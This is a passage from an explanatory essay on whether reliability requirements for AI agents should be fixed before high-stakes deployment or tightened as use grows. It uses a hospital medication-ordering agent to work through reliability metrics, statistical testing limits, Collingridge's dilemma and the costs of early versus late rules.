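# Should reliability requirements for AI be set before high-stakes deployment or scale with it?

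## What a reliability requirement is, and what it means to set one early

A reliability requirement is a rule about how dependable a system must be before people trust it with a task. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such rules for decades. Governments and companies are still writing them for artificial intelligence, while AI systems move into high-stakes deployment. This is work in which a single error can cause death, serious injury, a large loss or irreversible harm. Much of the argument is about timing. An advance requirement is set before the high-stakes use it governs begins. A scaling requirement tightens as use spreads, as the possible harm gets worse, or as the systems become more independent or more capable.

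Suppose a hospital brings in an AI agent (a program that acts through other software instead of only answering questions) to handle medication orders. Normally a doctor writes an order and a pharmacist checks it before anyone dispenses the drug. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, a comparison of US and Finnish hospitals, the pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. At first the agent only flags problems with the order, and the pharmacist decides what to do. Later the agent checks, corrects and enters the order itself, and no pharmacist reviews it before the nurse gives the drug.

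The advisory stage is close. NUHS (2026), a public hospital group in Singapore, describes a tool, MedVerify, that flagged an order combining metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, with olanzapine, an antipsychotic, because the pair can cause movement disorders. Pharmacists there review almost 6,600 orders a day. MedVerify reached about 95% accuracy in early testing, and the group plans to roll out its pharmacy tools from the end of 2027. Unsupervised work is further off. Inspectors of US hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order beforehand, with exceptions such as emergencies.

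### Reliability, accuracy, capability and safety

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does its task under real conditions, while accuracy is its average score on a test. If MedVerify covered all 6,600 orders and its test score held up, it would get about 330 of them wrong every day. We can't tell from the score alone whether those errors are false alarms, which waste a pharmacist's time, or missed interactions, which hurt patients. We also can't tell whether the errors are random or cluster in one kind of order, such as children's doses, which a pharmacist could learn to double-check.

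*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts drawn from safety engineering. Consistency means the agent gives the same verdict each time it sees the same order. Robustness means the verdict stays the same when the wording changes or a database responds slowly. Predictability means the agent is less confident about orders it is about to get wrong, so it can hand them to a person. The fourth part is the severity of the remaining failures.

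They turn each part into a number. For consistency, they run a task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that handles an order correctly in three runs out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent scores 1 if it gets the order right every time or wrong every time, so a high consistency score doesn't show that the agent is correct.

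Capability is what a system can do at its best. Greater capability does not automatically make a system more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability across 15 models released over two years. They concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. They trace the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a failure in the safety requirements, which did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Software can do exactly what its specification demands and still bring down an aircraft. In the hospital, an agent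 that applies an outdated dosing table every single time is reliable and dangerous. An erratic agent might do little harm if a pharmacist rechecks everything it produces. (Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, for the severity of failures, and they keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would bury the rare disaster.)

### The four parts of a requirement

A usable reliability requirement has a measure, a threshold, an accepted way of proving that the system meets the threshold, and a consequence for failing, so "the agent must be 99.9% reliable" is not yet a requirement.

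US nursing homes already work under a medication rule with all four. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a home to keep its medication error rate below 5% and its residents free of any significant medication error. The rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. CMS, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, explains how inspectors check this in *Changes for Sub-Task 5E, Medication Pass Observation Protocol* (2013). They watch staff give at least 25 doses and compare what they saw with the prescriptions. A home that fails gets a formal citation, and the consequences can be more serious. In a case that reached HHS, the US health department, Iowa inspectors in 2019 classed a breach of the rule on significant errors as "immediate jeopardy".

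How a requirement is tested matters as much as its threshold. With 25 doses, one error gives a rate of 4% and the home passes, while two errors give 8% and it fails. If errors occur independently, a home whose true error rate is 10% will still pass about 27% of the time, and a home with a true rate of 3% will fail about 17% of the time. Before 2013, inspectors using the traditional protocol who saw an error had to watch another 20 to 25 doses. CMS dropped that second round, which changed the test but left the regulation's 5% threshold the same.

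The four parts are harder to apply to the hospital agent. Inspectors judge a nurse mainly against the doctor's order, but the agent's job is to judge the order itself, so somebody else has to supply the right answer. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues wrote 40 patient cases containing 91 known prescribing errors, 29 of which an expert panel rated as capable of causing serious harm. A hospital could measure the share of such errors that the agent misses and set the threshold at, say, one in a thousand. For proof, it could run the agent silently on live orders for some months while pharmacists do the actual checking, then compare the results. If the agent later misses more than the threshold allows, it goes back to advising.

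Bloomfield and Rushby regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political choice that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They also separate how safe a system is from how sure anyone can be of its safety. A requirement of "fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours" sets the level of safety, but without a required level of confidence, such as 95%, it leaves open how much proof is enough.

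### Announcing, binding and enforcing

Setting a requirement involves at least three steps: announcing the rule, making it legally binding, and starting to enforce it. The gaps between these steps can be short. CMS announced its new inspection protocol on 7 June 2013, declared it effective immediately, and set 1 July as the implementation date.

Regulators may also never enforce a requirement. US law treats some medical software as a device, with the duties that follow, when it gives a doctor one specific recommendation without alternatives. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency, which regulates drugs and devices in the US, does not intend to enforce those duties when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

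So a rule can be early in one sense and late in another. Suppose a regulator announces in 2027 that agents entering orders alone must meet a stated error rate, the rule binds from 2029, and inspections begin in 2030. If the hospital stops using pharmacists to check orders in 2028, the announcement comes before the high-stakes use, but the legal duty comes a year after it and the first inspection two years after. The early announcement may still help by giving the developer a target, but only if the developer believes the later dates will hold. The regulator must also decide what to do about agents that hospitals installed in 2028. Exempting them, known as grandfathering, can leave the oldest systems under the weakest rules.

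### What a requirement can scale with

A simple formula helps to keep the kinds of scaling apart. Let *N* be the number of orders a year, *p* the chance that the agent gets an order dangerously wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a person catches, and *s* the share of uncaught errors that end in serious harm. The expected number of seriously harmed patients is then

*H* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *s*.

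**Volume of use** is *N*. If the agent moves from a pilot ward with 66 orders a day to the whole group with 6,600, and the hospital wants no more harmed patients than before, *p* has to fall a hundredfold. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that minor risks may become intolerable at vast scale. A fair reply is that the pharmacists the agent replaces would also have made more errors over more orders. Someone who accepts that reply will cap the rate of harm rather than the total, so higher volume alone will not be a reason to tighten the requirement.

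Existing rules routinely get stricter as the **severity of harm** (*s*) increases. The nursing-home regulation allows an overall error rate just under 5% but no significant errors. Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and accept higher failure rates where the consequences are milder.

**Autonomy** affects harm by changing *c*. A pharmacist who catches nine in ten of the agent's dangerous errors lets one in ten through, so if the hospital removes her from the process, the agent must make a tenth as many dangerous errors to keep harm the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that requirements scale with autonomy, and US device law already does this roughly. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises a professional can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the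 advice. Software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment cannot use that exemption. The hospital's agent could therefore start outside device regulation and come under it when it begins to work alone. The boundary is not sharp, though. The National Law Review notes that the FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a professional can review the advice.

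**Capability** has no term of its own in the formula because it is a property of the model, not the ward. A more capable agent might justify its mistakes so convincingly that pharmacists catch fewer of them, which lowers *c*. It might also become able to change records across the whole hospital, which raises *s*. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, rely on scaling safeguards with capability. They define a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability, and make a conditional commitment to apply extra safeguards if a model reaches it.

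A reliability requirement can be set in advance and still scale with the stakes. For example, a regulator could publish a rule now that allows one dangerous error per thousand orders while the agent advises, one per hundred thousand when it works alone on common drugs, and one per million when it works alone on chemotherapy. (These figures are invented.) The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two labels suggest. It is about whether to set the stricter limits before anyone has experience with the agent under the looser ones.

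### Process standards, outcome standards and who writes them

The invented rule above is an outcome standard because it limits a measured result. A process standard governs how people build, check or run a system. The nursing-home regulation contains both. Besides the 5% limit, it requires a licensed pharmacist to review every resident's drugs at least once a month, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

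The choice between them affects how early a requirement can take effect. An inspector can confirm on the first day that a hospital has a pharmacist on duty or that a developer keeps test records, so a process standard can be enforced before there are any results to count. It may also lock in one way of working. For example, a rule that a pharmacist must review every order excludes the unsupervised agent, however good it becomes. An outcome standard leaves the design open, but somebody has to define failure and then observe enough cases to measure it.

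Several kinds of organisation set these requirements. Legislators write the broad rules, as the US Congress did for medical software in 2016, and regulators such as the FDA interpret them. Standards bodies supply technical detail. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 requires more rigorous development and a lower probability of failure when a dangerous failure would have worse consequences. Buyers also have great power. US hospitals submit to quality inspections partly because federal health insurance pays only those that meet its conditions. An insurer could refuse to cover orders that no pharmacist has seen, and the agent's developer could forbid unsupervised use in its terms. A hospital's insurer may impose an advance requirement years before the state does.

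### The two positions

Both sides accept some version of David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are hardest to foresee. They disagree about whether it is worse to set requirements before the effects are known or after the technology has become hard to change.

The case for fixing requirements first is that the hospital will come to depend on the agent while regulators are still learning about it. Once the agent works alone, the hospital cuts pharmacist posts, suppliers build their software around the agent's output, and the remaining staff get out of practice at checking orders by hand. If regulators then find that the agent misses one dangerous interaction in a thousand, a strict rule would shut down the pharmacy, and they will be tempted to write a rule that the agent can pass. This is lock-in, where an early choice becomes too hard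 to change even when people know of a better one. Regulators also don't have to wait for data to set the threshold. How many poisoned patients a society will accept is a question of values, and people can answer it more honestly before anyone's budget depends on the answer.

The case for scaling starts from the fact that regulators don't yet know how the agent will fail. In the study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists identified 61% of prescribing errors with an AI adviser and 46% without it, but their accuracy on wrong dosage regimens fell from 52% to 43% with the adviser. The study had only six pharmacists and used an AI model from 2024, and its overall differences were not statistically significant, so it is poor evidence about current tools. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report substantially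 higher accuracy when an AI model screens prescriptions under a pharmacist's supervision. Still, a committee drafting rules in advance could easily have missed that help from an AI might make pharmacists worse at spotting dosage errors. A premature constraint is a requirement fixed so early that it targets the wrong failure, demands something nobody can yet build, or blocks a better design. Delaying deployment can also harm patients, since the unaided pharmacists in Ong's study missed more than half of the errors. On this view, the regulator should let the agent advise on a few wards, count what goes wrong, and use that count to write the rule for unsupervised work.

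## How much reliability can be shown before a system is in use

A count of the agent's errors can support a rule only if it covers enough orders. Suppose the agent has a fixed chance *p* of making a serious error on any order, and one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of *n* orders in a row without a serious error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A hospital that sees such a clean run can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate so high that the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate left standing satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, for small *p* this gives

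*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also determines how long a test must be. To support a limit of one serious error in 10,000 orders, the agent has to process about 30,000 orders without a serious error. At 500 orders a day, that takes 60 days of running silently alongside the staff. The table also covers stricter and looser limits, with a second column for a hospital group as large as the one in Singapore.

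| Limit on serious errors | Error-free orders needed | Time at 500 orders a day | Time at 6,600 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days | half a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | 4.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 months | 45 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 16 years | 15 months |

A regulator would probably reserve a limit of one in a million for something like chemotherapy. If the group writes 50 chemotherapy orders a day, reaching three million would take 164 years instead of fifteen months. The most dangerous tasks are often rare, so the strictest limits tend to apply where evidence builds up most slowly.

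Good agents can also fail a test that requires a clean run. An agent whose true error rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 orders without a serious error, and even an agent whose rate is a tenth of the limit fails about one time in four. The regulator can instead plan a longer test that allows some errors. One error in about 47,000 orders, or two in about 63,000, supports the same limit with the same confidence.

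All of this assumes that somebody notices the errors, which the unaided pharmacists in Ong's study often failed to do. If staff notice only half of the agent's serious errors, 30,000 apparently clean orders support an upper limit of one serious error in 5,000 orders, not one in 10,000. Silent running can measure the agent's own error rate, but not the share of errors that doctors and pharmacists will catch once they start relying on it.

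### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Confirming that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single machine. The limit is reasonable, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

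In a 1993 NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but budgets for such expensive systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

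Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One possible shortcut was to measure how quickly failures become rarer as testers fix the bugs they find, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% by the sixth bug. They extended that trend and calculated that testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All these figures assume that a trend fitted to a few early bugs continues until the target is reached.

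Another shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But independence is an assumption, and when Knight and Leveson tested it on 27 versions of one program with a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Testing can't settle the matter for very rare failures either. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none.

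The same reasoning applies when a hospital has a second AI model, or a tired pharmacist, check the first agent's work. An order that confuses the agent is more likely than average to confuse the checker, so multiplying their separate error rates underestimates how many errors get past both.

The exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it could reach the one-in-a-billion standard after about 1.3 years of testing. The hospital agent is closer to this case than to flight control, because a developer can replay years of stored orders in days. But someone must still judge reliably whether each answer was right, even across three million replayed orders. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make much the same point about software in general in *Validation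 of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back after two decades. They argue that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the judge of correct answers could be trusted.

### How much prior confidence can help

Before assessing a system, regulators usually know who built it, what methods were used, and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper explains how much confidence in the system's reliability this knowledge can justify.

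If an observer with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the observer should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 95% chance of lasting about another 53. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch a billion. An observer who starts out more confident needs less testing, but one who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less expected a million before testing began.

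Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If a development method has met its target in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. That risk is acceptable for an office program but far too high for an aircraft. For the same reason, compliance with a process standard doesn't by itself show that a system is very reliable, even though good practice may well produce one that is.

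*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the clean-run calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015.

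These figures assume a perfect record. If the cars do sometimes kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers do, a test would need 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Less serious failures are much easier to measure because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough, and the fleet could cover those distances in two months and one month respectively. Robotaxi companies have since driven far more miles, but largely with paying passengers, after deployment.

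Specialists in software safety have criticised the calculation for considering only mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor argues that nobody develops a car without extensive precautions, and that it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that the hospital agent makes one serious error in 100,000 orders, but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to one in 1,000. After six days of testing and 3,000 clean orders, the regulator's estimate of the chance of a flaw drops from 10% to 0.6%. If the flaw would only raise the rate to one in 20,000, the same test lowers the estimate from 10% to just 9%. Short tests are therefore good at exposing an agent that is much worse than its developer believes, but nearly useless for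 detecting one that is somewhat worse. To rule out the smaller flaw, the regulator must run long tests or trust the developer's case.

### Long tasks and the reliability of current agents

An agent that handles a medication order has to read the record, look up interactions, work out a dose and enter the result, and it can fail at any of these steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 50-step task about 61%. To keep serious errors to one in 10,000 orders of 20 steps each, each step can go seriously wrong no more than about once in 200,000 times.

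Real agents are sometimes more reliable than this calculation predicts and sometimes less. Some notice a mistake and go back to fix it. But an agent may also misread a patient's weight at the start and then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong number. A regulator should therefore test whole orders, because a good score on individual steps doesn't show how errors combine.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic performed whole tasks. The models were released between early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The tasks came from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes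 bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of every instruction, made its tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. An AI model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation.

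They used these runs to compute twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability and two for the severity of failures. The consistency formula and three other calculations show how the approach works.

- Robustness to rewording is accuracy on the reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75.
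- The Brier score, which measures predictability, is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident in a wrong answer scores 0.19 on that task.
- The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations, which the researchers set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

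The safety formula gives the same score, 0.98, to an agent that commits a severe violation in 2% of its tasks and to one that commits a minor violation in 8%. A hospital would not consider the two equal, so a regulator who adopts such a score would need a separate limit on severe violations.

Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, and rule violations became rarer. Most agents also coped well with failing tools and changed data formats. Rewording requests caused more trouble, reducing some models' accuracy much more than others'. Consistency stayed low, with agents often failing to repeat a task they could solve, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, agents got better at telling their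 own successes from their failures, but they did not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

An unsupervised agent has to choose which orders to send to a pharmacist, so the lack of progress on GAIA matters more than the improvement in calibration. An agent that gives every order the same 95% confidence can be well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which orders to send.

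CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a similar pattern in an older Stanford study of more than 500 image-recognition models. Most changes to training improved one measure of reliability without affecting the others, although starting from a model already trained on broad data improved several. CSET concludes that a single test procedure for reliability would be a mistake. If a rule sets a threshold on one measure, developers can meet it without reducing the kind of failure that hurts people.

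Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The AI judge they used can make mistakes. They also set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents that need some randomness to perform at their best look better than they are.

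The sample is also far too small to certify an agent, though it wasn't meant to. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts. If an agent succeeded at all of them, the rule of three would support only the conclusion that it fails less than about 2.3% of the time, and repeated attempts at the same 26 tasks are little evidence of how it would do on a 27th. Tests like these can rank agents and expose weak ones, but they can't distinguish a rate of one serious error in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

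More data alone would not be enough, because a failure rate is meaningful only if people agree on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks the system will face, and under what conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are still unsettled for AI agents. A general assistant may encounter any website or instruction, and it may reach the right result in an unsafe way. A failure rate is easier to define for the medication agent, because it handles a known stream of orders in a known hospital and a panel of experts can say which errors are serious. Numerical limits are therefore more realistic for agents with a narrow job than for general-purpose ones.

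### Does greater capability make this redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to fall short of flawless for the foreseeable future, because researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. A flawless agent would also be reliable, so it might not need a separate reliability score. For agents that still make errors, it matters whether those errors cluster where a pharmacist can catch them.

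This is a good answer for open-ended work. It is weaker for narrow tasks, where accuracy may get very close to perfect, but a near-perfect score can still be compatible with too many serious errors. Take an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every order. Its consistency score is (2 × 0.999 − 1)², or an excellent 0.996. If all its errors are serious, it still makes ten times as many as a limit of one in 10,000 allows. As capability rises, the usual scores cluster near the top of the scale, and only counting rare errors over many trials can separate an acceptable agent from an unacceptable one. This takes longer as models improve, because failures become rarer.

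### Why a new version weakens old evidence

The rule of three assumes that the system in use is the one that passed the test, but software rarely stays the same for long. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can be than the old one. To be sure that a repair did no harm, the developer has to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. In some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

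Engineers in other fields avoid this problem by changing one part at a time, so most of the old evidence still applies. That is hard with an AI model, because replacing the model inside the hospital agent may change how the agent handles every kind of order. Average accuracy will probably go up, but the GAIA results show that a newer model can be worse at detecting its own mistakes.

If the regulator treats every new version as a new system, the hospital with 500 orders a day needs 60 clean days each time. A developer who updates the model every two months would then never have an approved version in use for more than a day or so. If the regulator lets all the old evidence carry over, a bad update reaches patients without any new testing. Under a workable rule between these two, the new version could replay stored orders, especially those that earlier versions got wrong, and then run silently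 for a shorter period while the approved version stays in use. As in the example with the hidden flaw, this would catch an update that made the agent much worse but could easily miss one that made it slightly worse.

Moving an agent to a new site raises the same difficulty, even if its software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict the difference from tests at the first site. An agent's clean record in a general hospital is weak evidence that it will be reliable in a children's hospital, where doses depend much more closely on weight.

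### Which limits a regulator can check in advance

For common orders, a hospital can check whether the agent stays within a limit of about one serious error in 10,000 before giving it any control, and a large hospital group can check a limit of one in 100,000. A regulator can therefore set a requirement at this level before any unsupervised use, provided there is an agreed definition of a serious error, reviewers who can recognise one, and a few months of silent running. Developers of self-driving cars can likewise produce early evidence on crashes and perhaps injuries.

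Demanding statistical proof that a system will cause no more than one catastrophe in a billion hours in effect bans the system, but the requirement is incomplete if regulators set that limit without demanding proof. Regulators have usually accepted other evidence instead, as aviation authorities did when they prescribed how developers must write and check software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while acknowledging how difficult it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

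Another response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s allowed designers to assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any safety-critical program, which pushed them towards separate backup systems. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something similar for AI, because they regard trial-and-error testing of a model as very weak evidence. They suggest putting a "guard", a simple and thoroughly verified program, between the model and the world. In the hospital, a guard could block any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's weight. If it reliably stops 99 in 100 dangerous errors, the agent can make a hundred times as many without causing more harm, so its test can be a hundred times shorter. But a guard only stops errors its designers anticipated, and this one would miss the wrong drug at a plausible dose.

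The same arithmetic applies to requirements that scale with deployment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start under looser limits, as long as everyone treats this as a political decision about acceptable risk and not as a technical finding. Kalra and Paddock call for pilot schemes and rules with scheduled reviews from the outset. Both proposals rely on real use for the missing evidence, and people will be harmed while it is gathered. If a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver, three deaths can be expected over the 275 million miles needed to show that it is no worse.

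How well gradual expansion works depends on how much harm people will accept. Suppose a hospital group tolerates *h* serious errors a year and wants to multiply the agent's workload by *k*. To be 95% confident that the total will stay within *h*, it needs about 3*k*/*h* years of error-free running at the present workload. If it tolerates 12 errors a year, it can double the workload after six error-free months, but a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. If it tolerates one disaster a century, *h* is 0.01 and the wait before doubling is 600 years. Small steps can therefore give timely warning of harms that happen several times a year, but almost none of disasters. Protection against disasters has to come from guards, backups and restrictions on what the agent can do, and the hospital needs these working before it expands.

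## Why timing matters: learning by waiting and learning by use

A hospital that expands its AI agent's work slowly gains information, but it postpones benefits, and errors reach patients in the meantime. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the information comes from and whether the hospital can still change course when it arrives.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people don't know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

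People learn a technology's effects late because early designs keep changing and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, the effects appear only once people deploy the technology and build it into economic life. The technology becomes harder to control because other things come to depend on it, as the hospital's staffing and its suppliers' software do on the agent.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, treat the dilemma as a reason to regulate early. They use it to defend the European Union's AI Act, which places stricter duties on AI in fields such as health care and employment. But their historical examples partly support adding requirements later. The drug thalidomide left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities before the United States required rigorous clinical trials. Waiting did terrible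 harm, but it was still possible to change how drug companies test their products. In aviation, the chance of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years. Authorities tightened the rules over those decades, so this looks more like a success for scaling requirements than for setting them early, though better engines and navigation must have helped too.

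Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions correctable. He thought that people deciding about a new technology often can't list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities, so better forecasting would not solve the problem. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with his remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform well when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The hospital could follow this advice by having pharmacists check some orders by hand every week and by storing its records in a format that a rival agent can read.

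This requires the hospital to pay for skills it hopes not to need. It also doesn't help patients whom the agent harms before anyone corrects it.

### What it is worth to be able to turn back

Economists use the term option value for what people gain by being able to decide later, when they know more. Suppose a hospital group is considering an agent for two years. A sound agent is worth 10 a year, in millions of dollars. A flawed one does 25 worth of harm a year, which leaves a net loss of 15. The chance of a flaw is 40%, so the expected value of a year's use is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next example.)

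Suppose also that a year of use on every ward is certain to reveal any flaw. If the group can switch the agent off, the first year breaks even on average, and the second has a 60% chance of bringing in 10 and otherwise brings in nothing, so the rollout is worth 6 on average. If the group can't switch the agent off because its pharmacists have left, the second year also breaks even on average, and the rollout is worth nothing. Being able to switch the agent off is therefore worth 6, even though the group has only a 40% chance of needing to do so.

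This is a reason to delay steps that are hard to reverse, but a rule can also be hard to reverse. If hospitals must all buy one certified type of agent, suppliers will stop developing the other types, leaving fewer options. A rule that hospitals must keep enough pharmacists to resume manual checking, however, preserves an option. A regulator therefore can't decide whether to act early or late based on option value alone.

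### When an early rule is worth the risk of being wrong

A second illustration compares the costs of an early rule and a late one. An early rule costs *C*, which covers compliance and any benefits the rule delays. With probability *q*, it targets the right failure and prevents the harm. A late rule always targets the right failure, but society first bears the interim harm *H* and then pays *R* to make the installed systems comply. If the early rule targets the wrong failure, undoing it costs a further *X*, and society still bears *H* and *R*.

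The late rule costs *H* + *R*. The early rule costs *C* for certain, plus *X* + *H* + *R* with probability 1 − *q*. The early rule is cheaper on average if

*C* + (1 − *q*)(*X* + *H* + *R*) < *H* + *R*,

which rearranges to

*q* > (*C* + *X*) / (*H* + *R* + *X*).

| Case | *C* | *X* | *H* | *R* | Early rule wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0.30 |
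| Cheap retrofit | 4 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Bad rule costs nothing to undo | 4 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 0.16 |
| Bad rule is very hard to undo | 4 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.53 |

With the starting figures, lock-in makes *R* so large that regulators should act early even if their rule is more likely to be wrong than right. If the hospital could fix its agent later for 2 instead of 15, perhaps with a software update, regulators should act early only if their rule is more likely to be right than wrong. If a small pilot also cut the interim harm to 1, waiting would cost 3 in total, which is less than the early rule costs even when it is right.

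Rules can get locked in too. Raising *X* from 5 to 20 weakens the case for acting early as much as the cheap retrofit does, and *X* depends partly on the legal form of the rule. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that President Trump revoked the October 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025, whereas the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend, although it has mechanisms for updating certain provisions. Anyone who argues for early rules on the grounds of lock-in therefore has to show that the technology will be harder to change than the rule. Collingridge's advice also applies to the rule, since a rule that can be undone without loss is worth trying at odds of about one in six.

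The formula favors late rules because it assumes that regulators always pass them and that they always work. Suppose instead that regulators have only an even chance of passing the late rule, and that society loses another 40 if they fail. The threshold then drops from 0.30 to 0.18. The formula also treats *q* as fixed, although regulators are more likely to be right once they have learned more. Economists who study the timing of AI regulation disagree largely because they assume different things about how that learning happens.

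### If knowledge comes with time

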